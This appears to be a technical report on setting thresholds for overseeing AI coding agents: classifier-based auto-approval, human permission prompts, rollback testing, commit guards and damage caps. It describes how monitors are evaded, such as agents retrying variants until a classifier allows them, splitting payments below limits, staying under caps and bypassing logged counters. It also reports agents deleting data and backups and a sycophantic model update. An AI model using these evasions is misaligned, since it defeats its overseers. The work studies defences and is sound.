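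Making the classifier more cautious about dangerous commands might not fix its misses on real actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

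With the false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, the risk of a false block grows with the length of the session. A session of 200 safe actions has a 55 percent chance of at least one false block if errors are independent, and a smaller chance if they cluster. That would be a serious problem if each block ended the session.

### When repeated blocks bring back the user

Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of it wrongly blocking three given actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. But after a block, the agent may try something similar, which the classifier may misjudge for the same reason. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. They can also happen when an agent keeps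 trying to do something it shouldn't.

The limit of 20 counts blocks over the whole session, so at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would reach it after about 5,000 safe actions on average. A session that runs for days could return to manual approval even if the agent never misbehaves. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. The count resets only when it reaches 20, and users can't change either limit.

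Claude Code no longer ends the process when it reaches a limit with no user present. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This saves the rest of the task, but also gives the agent more chances to find a version of the action that the classifier will allow. Suppose each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through. An agent that had to stop after three blocks would succeed 43 percent of the time, and one allowed ten attempts would succeed 84 percent of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so these figures only illustrate why the limit matters.

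OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts a turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The second limit depends on the rate of denials, so a long turn with occasional false denials won't trigger it. It would also miss an agent whose every sixth request is denied, because that agent would never reach ten denials in 50 reviews. Claude Code's limit would stop the same agent after about 120 reviewed actions.

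### The trial with paid testers

Anthropic commissioned a trial to compare its classifier with people. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

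The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
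| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. This would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but someone would have had to answer every prompt.

The table also shows that testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If the system had responded to each alarm by showing testers an ordinary prompt and following their answer, most of the classifier's correct alarms would have prevented nothing. A prompt that explained why the classifier blocked the command might have worked better, but the trial didn't test one.

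Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked through quickly from the start.

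The trial doesn't establish how well developers protect their own work, because the testers had no project to lose and knew less about what normal activity looked like. Developers at work might be more careful, or months of use might have led them to approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and it has not published how many different commands the trial used. If the 1,053 prompts repeated a small set, the classifier's 89 percent is less certain than the sample size suggests.

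Most importantly for choosing a threshold, the trial's published results include no false-positive rate for either side. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent rate came from a test on a different set of actions, reported five months earlier, so combining it with the 89 percent doesn't give a measured operating point.

### What users do with their prompts

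In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic contrasts this figure with the rate for plans, which describe what the agent intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39 percent of plans, but many of those rejections are probably requests for revisions, since someone who rejects a plan can keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The contrast suggests that people read plans more closely than permission prompts, but it doesn't show that they would notice a danger in a plan.

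Users' settings give stronger evidence that prompts are a burden. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered Python or other tools that can run any code. 62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with checks turned off.

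The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic usage study, says new users fully approve about 20 percent of sessions in advance and more experienced users give the agent more freedom. The experienced users may have learned to trust it, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

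Two small independent studies found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt had given too little information, for example by showing a script's name but not what it would do. Some reports fell into both groups. Because the study covered only reports of harm, it can't show how often approval prevented harm.

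Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. In sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, a model graded the severity of any harm and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent.

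This comparison may be misleading because users choose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for routine work but checks every action himself when the agent can change production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more work that could go seriously wrong, even if the reviewers are good. The comparison also includes only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share there will look smaller. Anthropic's figures are therefore consistent with the trial's result, but they are not a second controlled test of it.

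### Automatic review in Codex

Codex reduces the number of prompts mainly by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files but can't reach the network by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with figures from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions reached the user, compared with 720 under manual approval.

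Seven denials are about 1 percent of the reviewed actions but 0.07 percent of all actions, so any comparison with auto mode has to use the same denominator.

OpenAI's estimate of unnecessary denials is also weak because it relies on users' approvals being correct. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of actions that users had already approved, and the estimate counts the other 0.9 percent as false alarms. If those users clicked as automatically as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, some of those denials may have been correct.

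OpenAI measured misses largely on synthetic cases because dangerous actions were too rare in its own traffic. The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the prompt injection figure to 90.2 percent. Trębacz and colleagues say that researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. That defence is reasonable, but it means the miss rate depends partly on a judgement about severity.

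A sandbox enforces its boundary more reliably than a classifier can, but the automatic reviewer never checks actions inside it. An agent can therefore delete source files in a folder it is allowed to edit without triggering a review. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left Codex out of its comparison because most of the harms in its tests happened within the workspace, where the reviewer would not check them.

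### What the reviewer can see

Wu and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode on tasks where a harmless-looking command runs a harmful tool. In one example, a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile. The "clean" command deletes only those files in one project but also deletes source code in another, because a file in the project defines what the command does. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell whether it will delete source code.

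For each of 102 dangerous tasks, Wu and colleagues made a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The agent caused harm in 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks without any approval system and in 62.7 percent with auto mode, which also blocked 3.9 percent of the safe twins. On SABER, a broader set of coding tasks, auto mode reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7 to 14.8 percent. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so they tested auto mode's design and not the version that Anthropic's customers use. In an independent stress test with ambiguous requests, auto mode also allowed dangerous actions.

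They then replaced the built-in check with one that ran each command in an isolated container and gave the classifier a summary of its effects. With the same models, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent, and blocks on safe twins fell from 3.9 to 2.0 percent. No threshold on the original score could have lowered both rates, because the dangerous command and its twin looked the same to the classifier.

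People face the same limit. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in deployed products show only the raw command on a single line. In daily use, people may therefore miss some dangerous commands because they have too little information rather than because they are tired. That explanation fits Anthropic's trial less well, because the danger was clear from the text of the commands.

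### How many prompts to send

When a person must approve each flagged action, the threshold affects both how many dangerous actions reach the reviewer and how carefully the reviewer checks them. Suppose a threshold produces *n* prompts per session. Let *R*(*n*) be the share of dangerous actions that appear in those prompts, and let *c*(*n*) be the share of those that the reviewer blocks. The system then prevents *R*(*n*) × *c*(*n*) of all dangerous actions. Lowering the threshold increases *R* but may reduce *c*, so it prevents more dangerous actions only if *R* grows by a larger factor than *c* shrinks.

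An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a high threshold produces 20 prompts in a long session, covering 60 percent of the dangerous actions, while a low one produces 200 prompts, covering 90 percent. Assume the reviewer blocks 17 percent of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that, as in Anthropic's trial. Assume also that the dangerous actions are spread evenly over the session.

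| | 20 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions shown to the reviewer | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those the reviewer blocks | 17% | 8% |
| Dangerous actions prevented | 10.2% | 7.2% |

The lower threshold raises the monitor's recall but prevents less harm, and it produces ten times as many prompts. Both results are poor because the reviewer misses too many of the dangerous actions that the monitor flags. If the reviewer caught 80 percent of them regardless of the number of prompts, the lower threshold would prevent 72 percent of all dangerous actions and the higher one 48 percent.

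Fewer prompts don't always improve attention, however. In a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went too far. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the user the other ten, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, so removing almost half of the prompts produced no visible improvement.

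The two studies may not conflict, because their overall detection rates aren't comparable. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while the lowest detection rate in Anthropic's trial came after 50. Yan's prompts also used plain language, and some of the unauthorised actions were mild. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example, but far fewer approved a public post about the user's travel.

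A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, participants approved 67 percent of these requests. The "ask" setting protects users from such actions only if they refuse them.

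*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated agent approvals, assuming that each prompt made the next approval more likely. The best approval policy depended on how strong this fatigue was assumed to be, so an operator can't choose a prompt limit just from knowing that people get tired. The paper also simulated an attacker who split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack always worked when the policy checked each payment separately and never worked when it also limited the total over a period. An operator who raises an approval threshold to reduce the reviewer's workload may therefore also need to limit the total.

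Operators can measure *c*(*n*) for their own reviewers by planting harmless imitations of dangerous prompts, as Anthropic's trial did, and randomising when they appear. They also need to record how often reviewers refuse safe actions, which the trial didn't do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These reviews are more likely to help if routine prompts haven't used up the reviewer's attention.

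## Rollback: comparing versions and undoing an agent's actions

When a reviewer or a classifier lets a harmful action through, the operator may still be able to reverse it. Rollback can mean undoing the action or restoring an earlier model, prompt or configuration. Lonkar (2026) stresses in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that restoring a configuration can't undo an agent's irreversible effects on the outside world.

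### Running the old version alongside the new one

In a staged release, also called a canary release, the operator gives a small share of users the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5 to 10 percent of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back at once if quality or user satisfaction falls. The score is the difference between the two versions' rates of harm or error, and the operator withdraws the new version when that difference reaches the threshold.

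The old version has to run alongside the new one because conditions change. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed a marketing assistant through successive releases, and the assistant's success rate fell as the test questions became harder. Anyone comparing each release with its predecessor's recorded score would have wrongly attributed the drop to the software. Assigning users to versions at random also prevents the new version from getting, for example, all the most adventurous users.

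Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If the trigger allows each release to raise the harm rate by 0.1 percentage points, ten releases could raise it from 0.5 to 1.5 percent without setting off the trigger. Lonkar therefore proposes comparing each version's protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version. Lonkar supports this proposal with theory and a simulation, but no test on a real agent.

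### How many cases the comparison needs

Agents' results vary from run to run, so a new version will often look slightly worse by chance. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* makes automatic rollback the default when quality crosses a threshold after release, but gives no method for choosing the threshold.

Suppose the old version causes harm in 0.5 percent of sessions, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 1 percent. The operator accepts a 5 percent chance of rolling back a version that is no worse, and wants a 90 percent chance of catching the rise. With *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the two harm rates, the number of sessions needed on each version is approximately

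*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Setting the threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero keeps false alarms to 5 percent. A real rise must lie another 1.282 standard errors above the threshold to be caught 90 percent of the time. The formula gives 8.56 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 5,100 sessions per version. If the old version had 25 harmful sessions, the operator would roll back the new one if it had 39 or more.

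| Rise in the harm rate | Sessions needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.5% to 5% | 220 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 5,100 |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | 94,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 257,000 |

If a service has 1,000 sessions a day and sends 10 percent of them to a new version, that version would handle 200 sessions in 48 hours. Even if the harm rate had doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent, the operator would expect only two harmful sessions instead of one. One or two days is therefore long enough to detect a problem in a busy service, or a drastic failure in any service, but too short to detect a modest rise in harm in a small one.

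Giving the new version less traffic exposes fewer people to it but takes longer. With a 5 percent share, the new version needs about 3,500 sessions, rather than the 5,100 it needs under an even split, because the old version's rate is known more precisely. Collecting them takes about 70,000 sessions in total, compared with 10,200 under an even split.

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. One user's sessions tend to resemble each other, so operators usually assign whole users or devices to a version. They then need more sessions than the table shows.

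### Looking before the sample is complete

If a new version is deleting people's files, a team won't want to wait for 5,100 sessions before undoing it, but the 5 percent false-alarm rate applies only to a single test at the end. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 releases in which the two versions were identical, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. A sequential test, whose error limit covers all the checks together, raised none.

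For rare harms, an operator can run a sequential test on the incidents alone. If both versions get equal traffic and are equally safe, each incident is equally likely to come from either one. If the new version is twice as harmful, two-thirds of incidents will come from it. The operator starts at 1, multiplies by 4/3 for each incident on the new version and by 2/3 for each on the old, and rolls back if the product reaches 20. The chance of ever rolling back an equally safe version is at most 5 percent. If the harm rate has risen from 0.5 to 1 percent, the rule triggers a rollback after about 3,700 sessions per version on average. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, it does so after about 250.

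That rule never establishes that the new version is safe, so the operator also needs a rule for completing the release. Lindon and colleagues stop their test once they are confident that any remaining difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chooses.

At Netflix, the test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing and about 65 seconds to detect a slower start to playback. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Detecting problems this quickly depends on a huge stream of events, which few agent operators will have.

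False alarms do harm here too, because rolling back a good version discards its improvements. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a staged release on 13 data streams. Their system sent a fifth of cases to a newly retrained model and withdrew it if its accuracy fell more than a set margin below the old model's. They describe this check as a practical screen with no calibrated error rate, and they ran it repeatedly. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and exactly one of the two models is right in 20 percent of cases. A new model as accurate as the old one would then fail a single check of 300 cases about 12 percent of the time.

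In Sadeghian and colleagues' tests, removing the staged check and rollback improved results on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction. The check had rejected many models that would have been worth keeping. The tests used conventional classifiers and penalized every error equally, so there were no rare disasters for rollback to prevent. The result is a reason to avoid triggers that fire too easily where mistakes do little harm, but it is weak evidence about agents that can do serious damage.

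### Harm that the comparison doesn't measure

Even a perfectly chosen threshold detects only what its metric measures. Lindon and colleagues note that two versions can have the same average delay while one produces far more very long delays, so their test compares whole distributions. Because it is so general, the test is too coarse for rare harms. With 5,100 sessions per version and a 5 percent error limit, it can detect a difference only if the gap is about 8 percentage points. An operator may need one test for general quality and another for counts of harmful incidents.

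In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before release the company ran safety evaluations and tests of ability and behaviour, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in a randomised comparison. The comparison measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

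The behaviour tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

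A stricter threshold on the user comparison would probably not have stopped the update, because the new version was doing well in that comparison. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same kind of approval it had used to train it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when user comparisons look good, but gave no numeric threshold for doing so. The expert testers were right in this case, but one case can't show how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

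Automated judges can also miss a decline. Lonkar notes that a new version's style may affect how a judge scores it, and recommends checking the judge against a trusted evaluation for every new version. If the judge misses harm more often in the new version's outputs, collecting more sessions will make the operator more confident in a wrong comparison.

### Undoing an agent's work

To undo an agent's actions, an operator needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of whatever the agent can change) from before the harm began. If a system keeps only its latest hourly checkpoint and people take two hours to notice a corrupted table, the checkpoint will contain the corruption. The agent must also be unable to delete the checkpoint, which the agent at PocketOS could do.

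Restoring files alone may not be enough. If a hostile web page has planted an instruction in the agent's long-term memory, the agent can repeat the damage as soon as it restarts. But restoring an entire shared database would also erase other people's work since the checkpoint, so the operator may prefer a compensating action that corrects the specific error, such as refunding a wrong payment.

No checkpoint can make someone forget a leaked password. For actions like this, the system has to intervene before they take effect.

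### Commit guards

An action that was safe when an agent planned it may be unsafe by the time it runs. For example, an agent may read that a data snapshot has passed validation and decide to put it into service. The action should not go ahead if the validation result has since changed to "failed", but it still should if someone has only added an audit note. A commit guard checks for such changes when the action takes effect.

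Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often these guards block actions that are still valid. They built 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, including restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access. A second program then changed the database just before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe and others didn't. They compared three guards over 3,520 scripted decisions each:

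| Guard | Blocks the action if | Unsafe actions, share of all decisions | Valid actions blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions, share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Epoch guard | Anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | The record the agent read has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | A condition for the action's safety no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

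The last column includes cases where the other program had already produced the right result, which is why the predicate guard scores higher than no guard.

The 80 percent figure comes from the test's design, in which four-fifths of the harmless changes altered the record itself. In a separate test with 16 programs making changes at once, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8 to 45.5 percent of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10 to 70 percent. To predict how often a guard would interrupt work, an operator would need to measure the share of harmless changes in their own system.

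The predicate guard's perfect score depends on someone listing every relevant condition. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that its rules didn't cover, such as deleting a file just after another job had started to rely on it. The predicate guard let all five through in every trial, while the two cruder guards stopped three of them. An operator could use the predicate guard for well-understood operations and the version guard for unfamiliar ones, though the version guard would block more actions needlessly.

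The version guard also has to get its version number from the surrounding software rather than from the language model. When it relied on the number the model wrote in its request, it let through unsafe actions in 4.9 percent of decisions, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number. It let through none when the software had recorded the number itself. The models' stated confidence was no substitute for a guard. It distinguished safe from unsafe actions little better than chance, because a model can't express doubt about a change it hasn't seen.

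The guard's message after it blocks an action affects whether the agent tries again. When no retry could be safe, models still retried 48.2 percent of the time if they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 1.6 percent of the time when the message included the failed condition and its current value. These models were fairly small, so the exact rates may not hold for stronger agents.

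### How reversibility moves the threshold

A reversible action does less lasting damage, so it can run at a higher suspicion score before it requires human approval. This only works if someone notices the problem in time to undo the action.

Take the earlier invented example, where an unsafe action does 1,000 units of damage, an approval request costs 1 and the reviewer catches 80 percent of unsafe actions. Undoing the action costs 20 and leaves 60 units of permanent damage, for a total of 80. If the operator notices in time with probability *d*, the expected loss from letting an unsafe action run is

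*L* = 80*d* + 1,000(1 − *d*)

Asking prevents 80 percent of that loss, so it is worthwhile once the probability that the action is unsafe reaches 1/(0.8 × *L*).

| Chance of noticing in time | Expected loss from an unsafe action | Ask from |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (or the action is irreversible) | 1,000 | 0.125% |
| 50% | 540 | 0.23% |
| 90% | 172 | 0.73% |
| 100% | 80 | 1.56% |

The threshold rises more than twelvefold when an action is fully reversible, but it doesn't quite double when there is only a 50% chance that someone will notice a mistake in time to undo it. An operator who labels file deletion "reversible" because backups exist, without checking how quickly anyone would notice the files were gone, will set the threshold far too high.

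Operators can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying its final step. They can hold a payment for an hour so that there is time to cancel it, or keep deleted files in a recycling folder for a month. An action can also stop being reversible, for example when a backup job fails. Before a deletion, a commit guard can check for a recent backup on separate storage. If there isn't one, the system should apply the lower threshold for irreversible actions.

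## Emergency stops: limits worked back from tolerable damage

Most operators have had too few emergencies to fit a shutdown threshold to them, and many have had none. If a company has had three and a proposed threshold would have caught them all, the threshold's miss rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The company has probably also fixed whatever caused those three, so the next emergency is likely to look different.

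Engineers who build protection against rare disasters first decide how much damage is tolerable, then calculate how early a stop has to begin to keep the damage within that limit.

### Working back from the limit

Suppose a company can afford to lose at most 10,000 customer records. Its agent can delete 50 a second, a stop takes 60 seconds to work, and the counter of deleted records may be 500 short. The agent could delete 3,000 more records during those 60 seconds, so the stop has to begin by the time the true number reaches 7,000. Since the counter may be 500 short, it has to trigger when the counter reads 6,500. In general,

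threshold = damage limit − (maximum rate of damage × response delay) − measurement error

The response delay runs from when the count reaches the threshold until the last deletion. If the counter updates only every 30 seconds, the agent could delete another 1,500 records before the monitor detects this, so the threshold falls to 5,000. The delay also includes any time spent waiting for a person to confirm the stop.

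| Response delay | Stop when the counter reads |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9,000 |
| 60 seconds | 6,500 |
| 180 seconds | 500 |
| More than 190 seconds | No threshold is low enough |

In the two hours that Meta took to catch its agent's data exposure, the agent in this example could delete 360,000 records.

The formula has to use the agent's fastest possible rate, which may be far above its usual one. If it can start ten copies of itself, they could delete 30,000 records in the minute before the stop takes effect. The company would then have to slow the agent down, for example by limiting the database to 100 deletions a second, which gives a threshold of 3,500. To stop a single command like the one at PocketOS, the database would have to check the size of each deletion before running it and refuse any that would take the total over the limit.

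The formula gives the highest threshold that keeps the damage within the limit, but not how often that threshold will stop ordinary work. The company can find that out from its logs, which contain plenty of safe days. If a nightly clean-up often removes 8,000 old records, a threshold of 6,500 will keep interrupting it. Cutting the delay to 10 seconds would raise the threshold to 9,000 and let the clean-up finish.

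### How nuclear plants set their trip points

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires similar reasoning for the automatic shutdown, or trip, of a reactor. Under the rule quoted in the NRC's draft guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a plant must choose each setting so that the automatic action corrects the problem "before a safety limit is exceeded". The draft defines three values, which correspond to the steps in the records example:

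| Value | Meaning in a reactor | Records example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Protects the barriers that hold in radioactive material | 10,000 |
| Analytical limit | Where the safety analysis assumes that protective action starts | 7,000 |
| Limiting setpoint | The least cautious threshold allowed, after subtracting instrument uncertainty | 6,500 |

The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, part of the safety case for a Westinghouse reactor, gives a worked example. One trip has a threshold of 109 percent of rated power, as indicated by neutron flux. But the accident analysis assumes that the trip happens only at 118 percent, that the control rods begin to fall 0.9 seconds later, and that they take another 2.47 seconds to reach the dashpots that cushion the end of their drop.

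The gap between 109 and 118 covers five sources of error, each given as a percentage of rated power. They are the measurement of the plant's heat output (2.0), uneven power across the core (7.8), the permitted mismatch between the flux sensors and the heat measurement (2.0), instrument drift (0.84) and temperature effects (0.48). The designers combined them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

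√(2.0² + 7.8² + 2.0² + 0.84² + 0.48²) = 8.4

Adding 8.4 to 109 gives 117.4, just under the 118 in the analysis. Adding the five errors directly would give 13.1 and lower the threshold to about 105 percent, closer to normal full power, where false trips are more likely. The square-root method assumes that the errors are independent, so they are unlikely to all be at their worst at once.

Errors in counting an agent's actions may not be independent or even random. An agent that finds a way to delete records without using the logged command will make the counter read low every time. The operator should subtract the largest possible undercount when setting the threshold. If the undercount has no upper limit, the operator can't use the counter to enforce a damage limit.

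The current version, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard that requires each random error estimate to cover 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence. This is the same kind of guarantee as the upper confidence bound on a false-positive rate. An AI operator could meet it for the response delay by timing 59 independent stop drills and using the longest time. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends testing containment every quarter, and at that pace 59 drills would take almost 15 years. If there are too few measurements, the nuclear standard calls for a bounding estimate with documented reasons. For an agent, this might be the longest time that a login token can keep working after someone revokes it.

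The method still requires a judgement about how much risk to accept. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the 2014 draft because it allowed only a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding the analytical limit. If errors follow a bell curve, accepting a 5 percent chance instead would shrink the margin by about a sixth.

According to the preface to the endorsed standard, ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), the most common reason thresholds drifted out of compliance was too small a margin for instrument error and changing conditions. Some plants had set the threshold equal to the limit, with no apparent margin. An AI operator who can tolerate losing 10,000 records makes the same mistake by capping deletions at 10,000.

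### China's circuit breaker

Unlike neutrons in a reactor, people who know about a threshold may change their behavior depending on where it is set. This seems to have happened in China's stock market in January 2016.

On 1 January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a circuit breaker that stopped all trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5 percent from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. The index fell to the first limit at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and to the second at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58 a.m., after about a minute of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the breaker had amplified the market's swings, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of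 Finland.

In Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), a broker said of the first day's fall that investors "rushed to the door" during the first stage because they feared a further drop. Economists call this the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being locked in, and their selling pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt.

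Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of index futures. As the index fell towards a limit, the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility did not change much, but sudden price jumps became more likely. Demand for immediate trades also rose, while the supply of offers did not. In a period before the rule existed, when the index moved far enough that it would have triggered a halt, the distance to the would-be limit had no significant effect on jumps.

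That comparison makes a magnet effect plausible, but the rule was in force for only four trading days and halted trading on two of them, so anything else unusual about those two days could have contributed to the result. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found that the halts increased volatility and made prices slower to adjust to new information, but they studied the same two days. Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes one study of US Treasury bond futures, in which prices near a limit tended to reverse, and another of Korean shares, which found a magnet effect. Most of this older research concerns price limits on single assets, which let traders keep trading everything else.

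An AI agent that can see its remaining allowance might also change its behaviour near the limit, for example by rushing through deletions without checking them first. An operator could test for this by randomly varying the cap between runs and measuring whether deletions speed up as the agent nears it. An attacker would instead stay just below the threshold, as in the earlier simulation of split payments. If the counter resets every day, an agent that deletes 6,400 records a day never triggers the stop but removes 44,800 in a week, so the operator also needs a weekly cap.

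### Counting actions instead of scoring them

An operator can set a cap on deletions, payments or messages without labelled examples of attacks. The operator has to know the tolerable damage, the agent's top speed, the response delay and the counting error, and can estimate all four before anything goes wrong. The cap also works whatever caused the deletions, whether a hostile web page or a badly written request.

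But a counter detects only harm that grows with the number it counts. An email that leaks a password adds one to the message count, just as a harmless email does. A spending cap wouldn't detect an agent that approves one unsafe design. For such harms, the operator still needs a monitor that assesses what each action does.

The count also has to suit the agent's work. AWS suggests tracking outgoing emails and access to several customers' data for a customer-support agent, and commands and code submissions for a coding agent. It recommends alarms based on each agent's normal range, which the software keeps updating. These alarms can pick up unusual behaviour well before it reaches a damage limit. But if an agent's deletions grow slowly enough, the range may grow with them, so an operator also needs a fixed cap based only on the tolerable damage.

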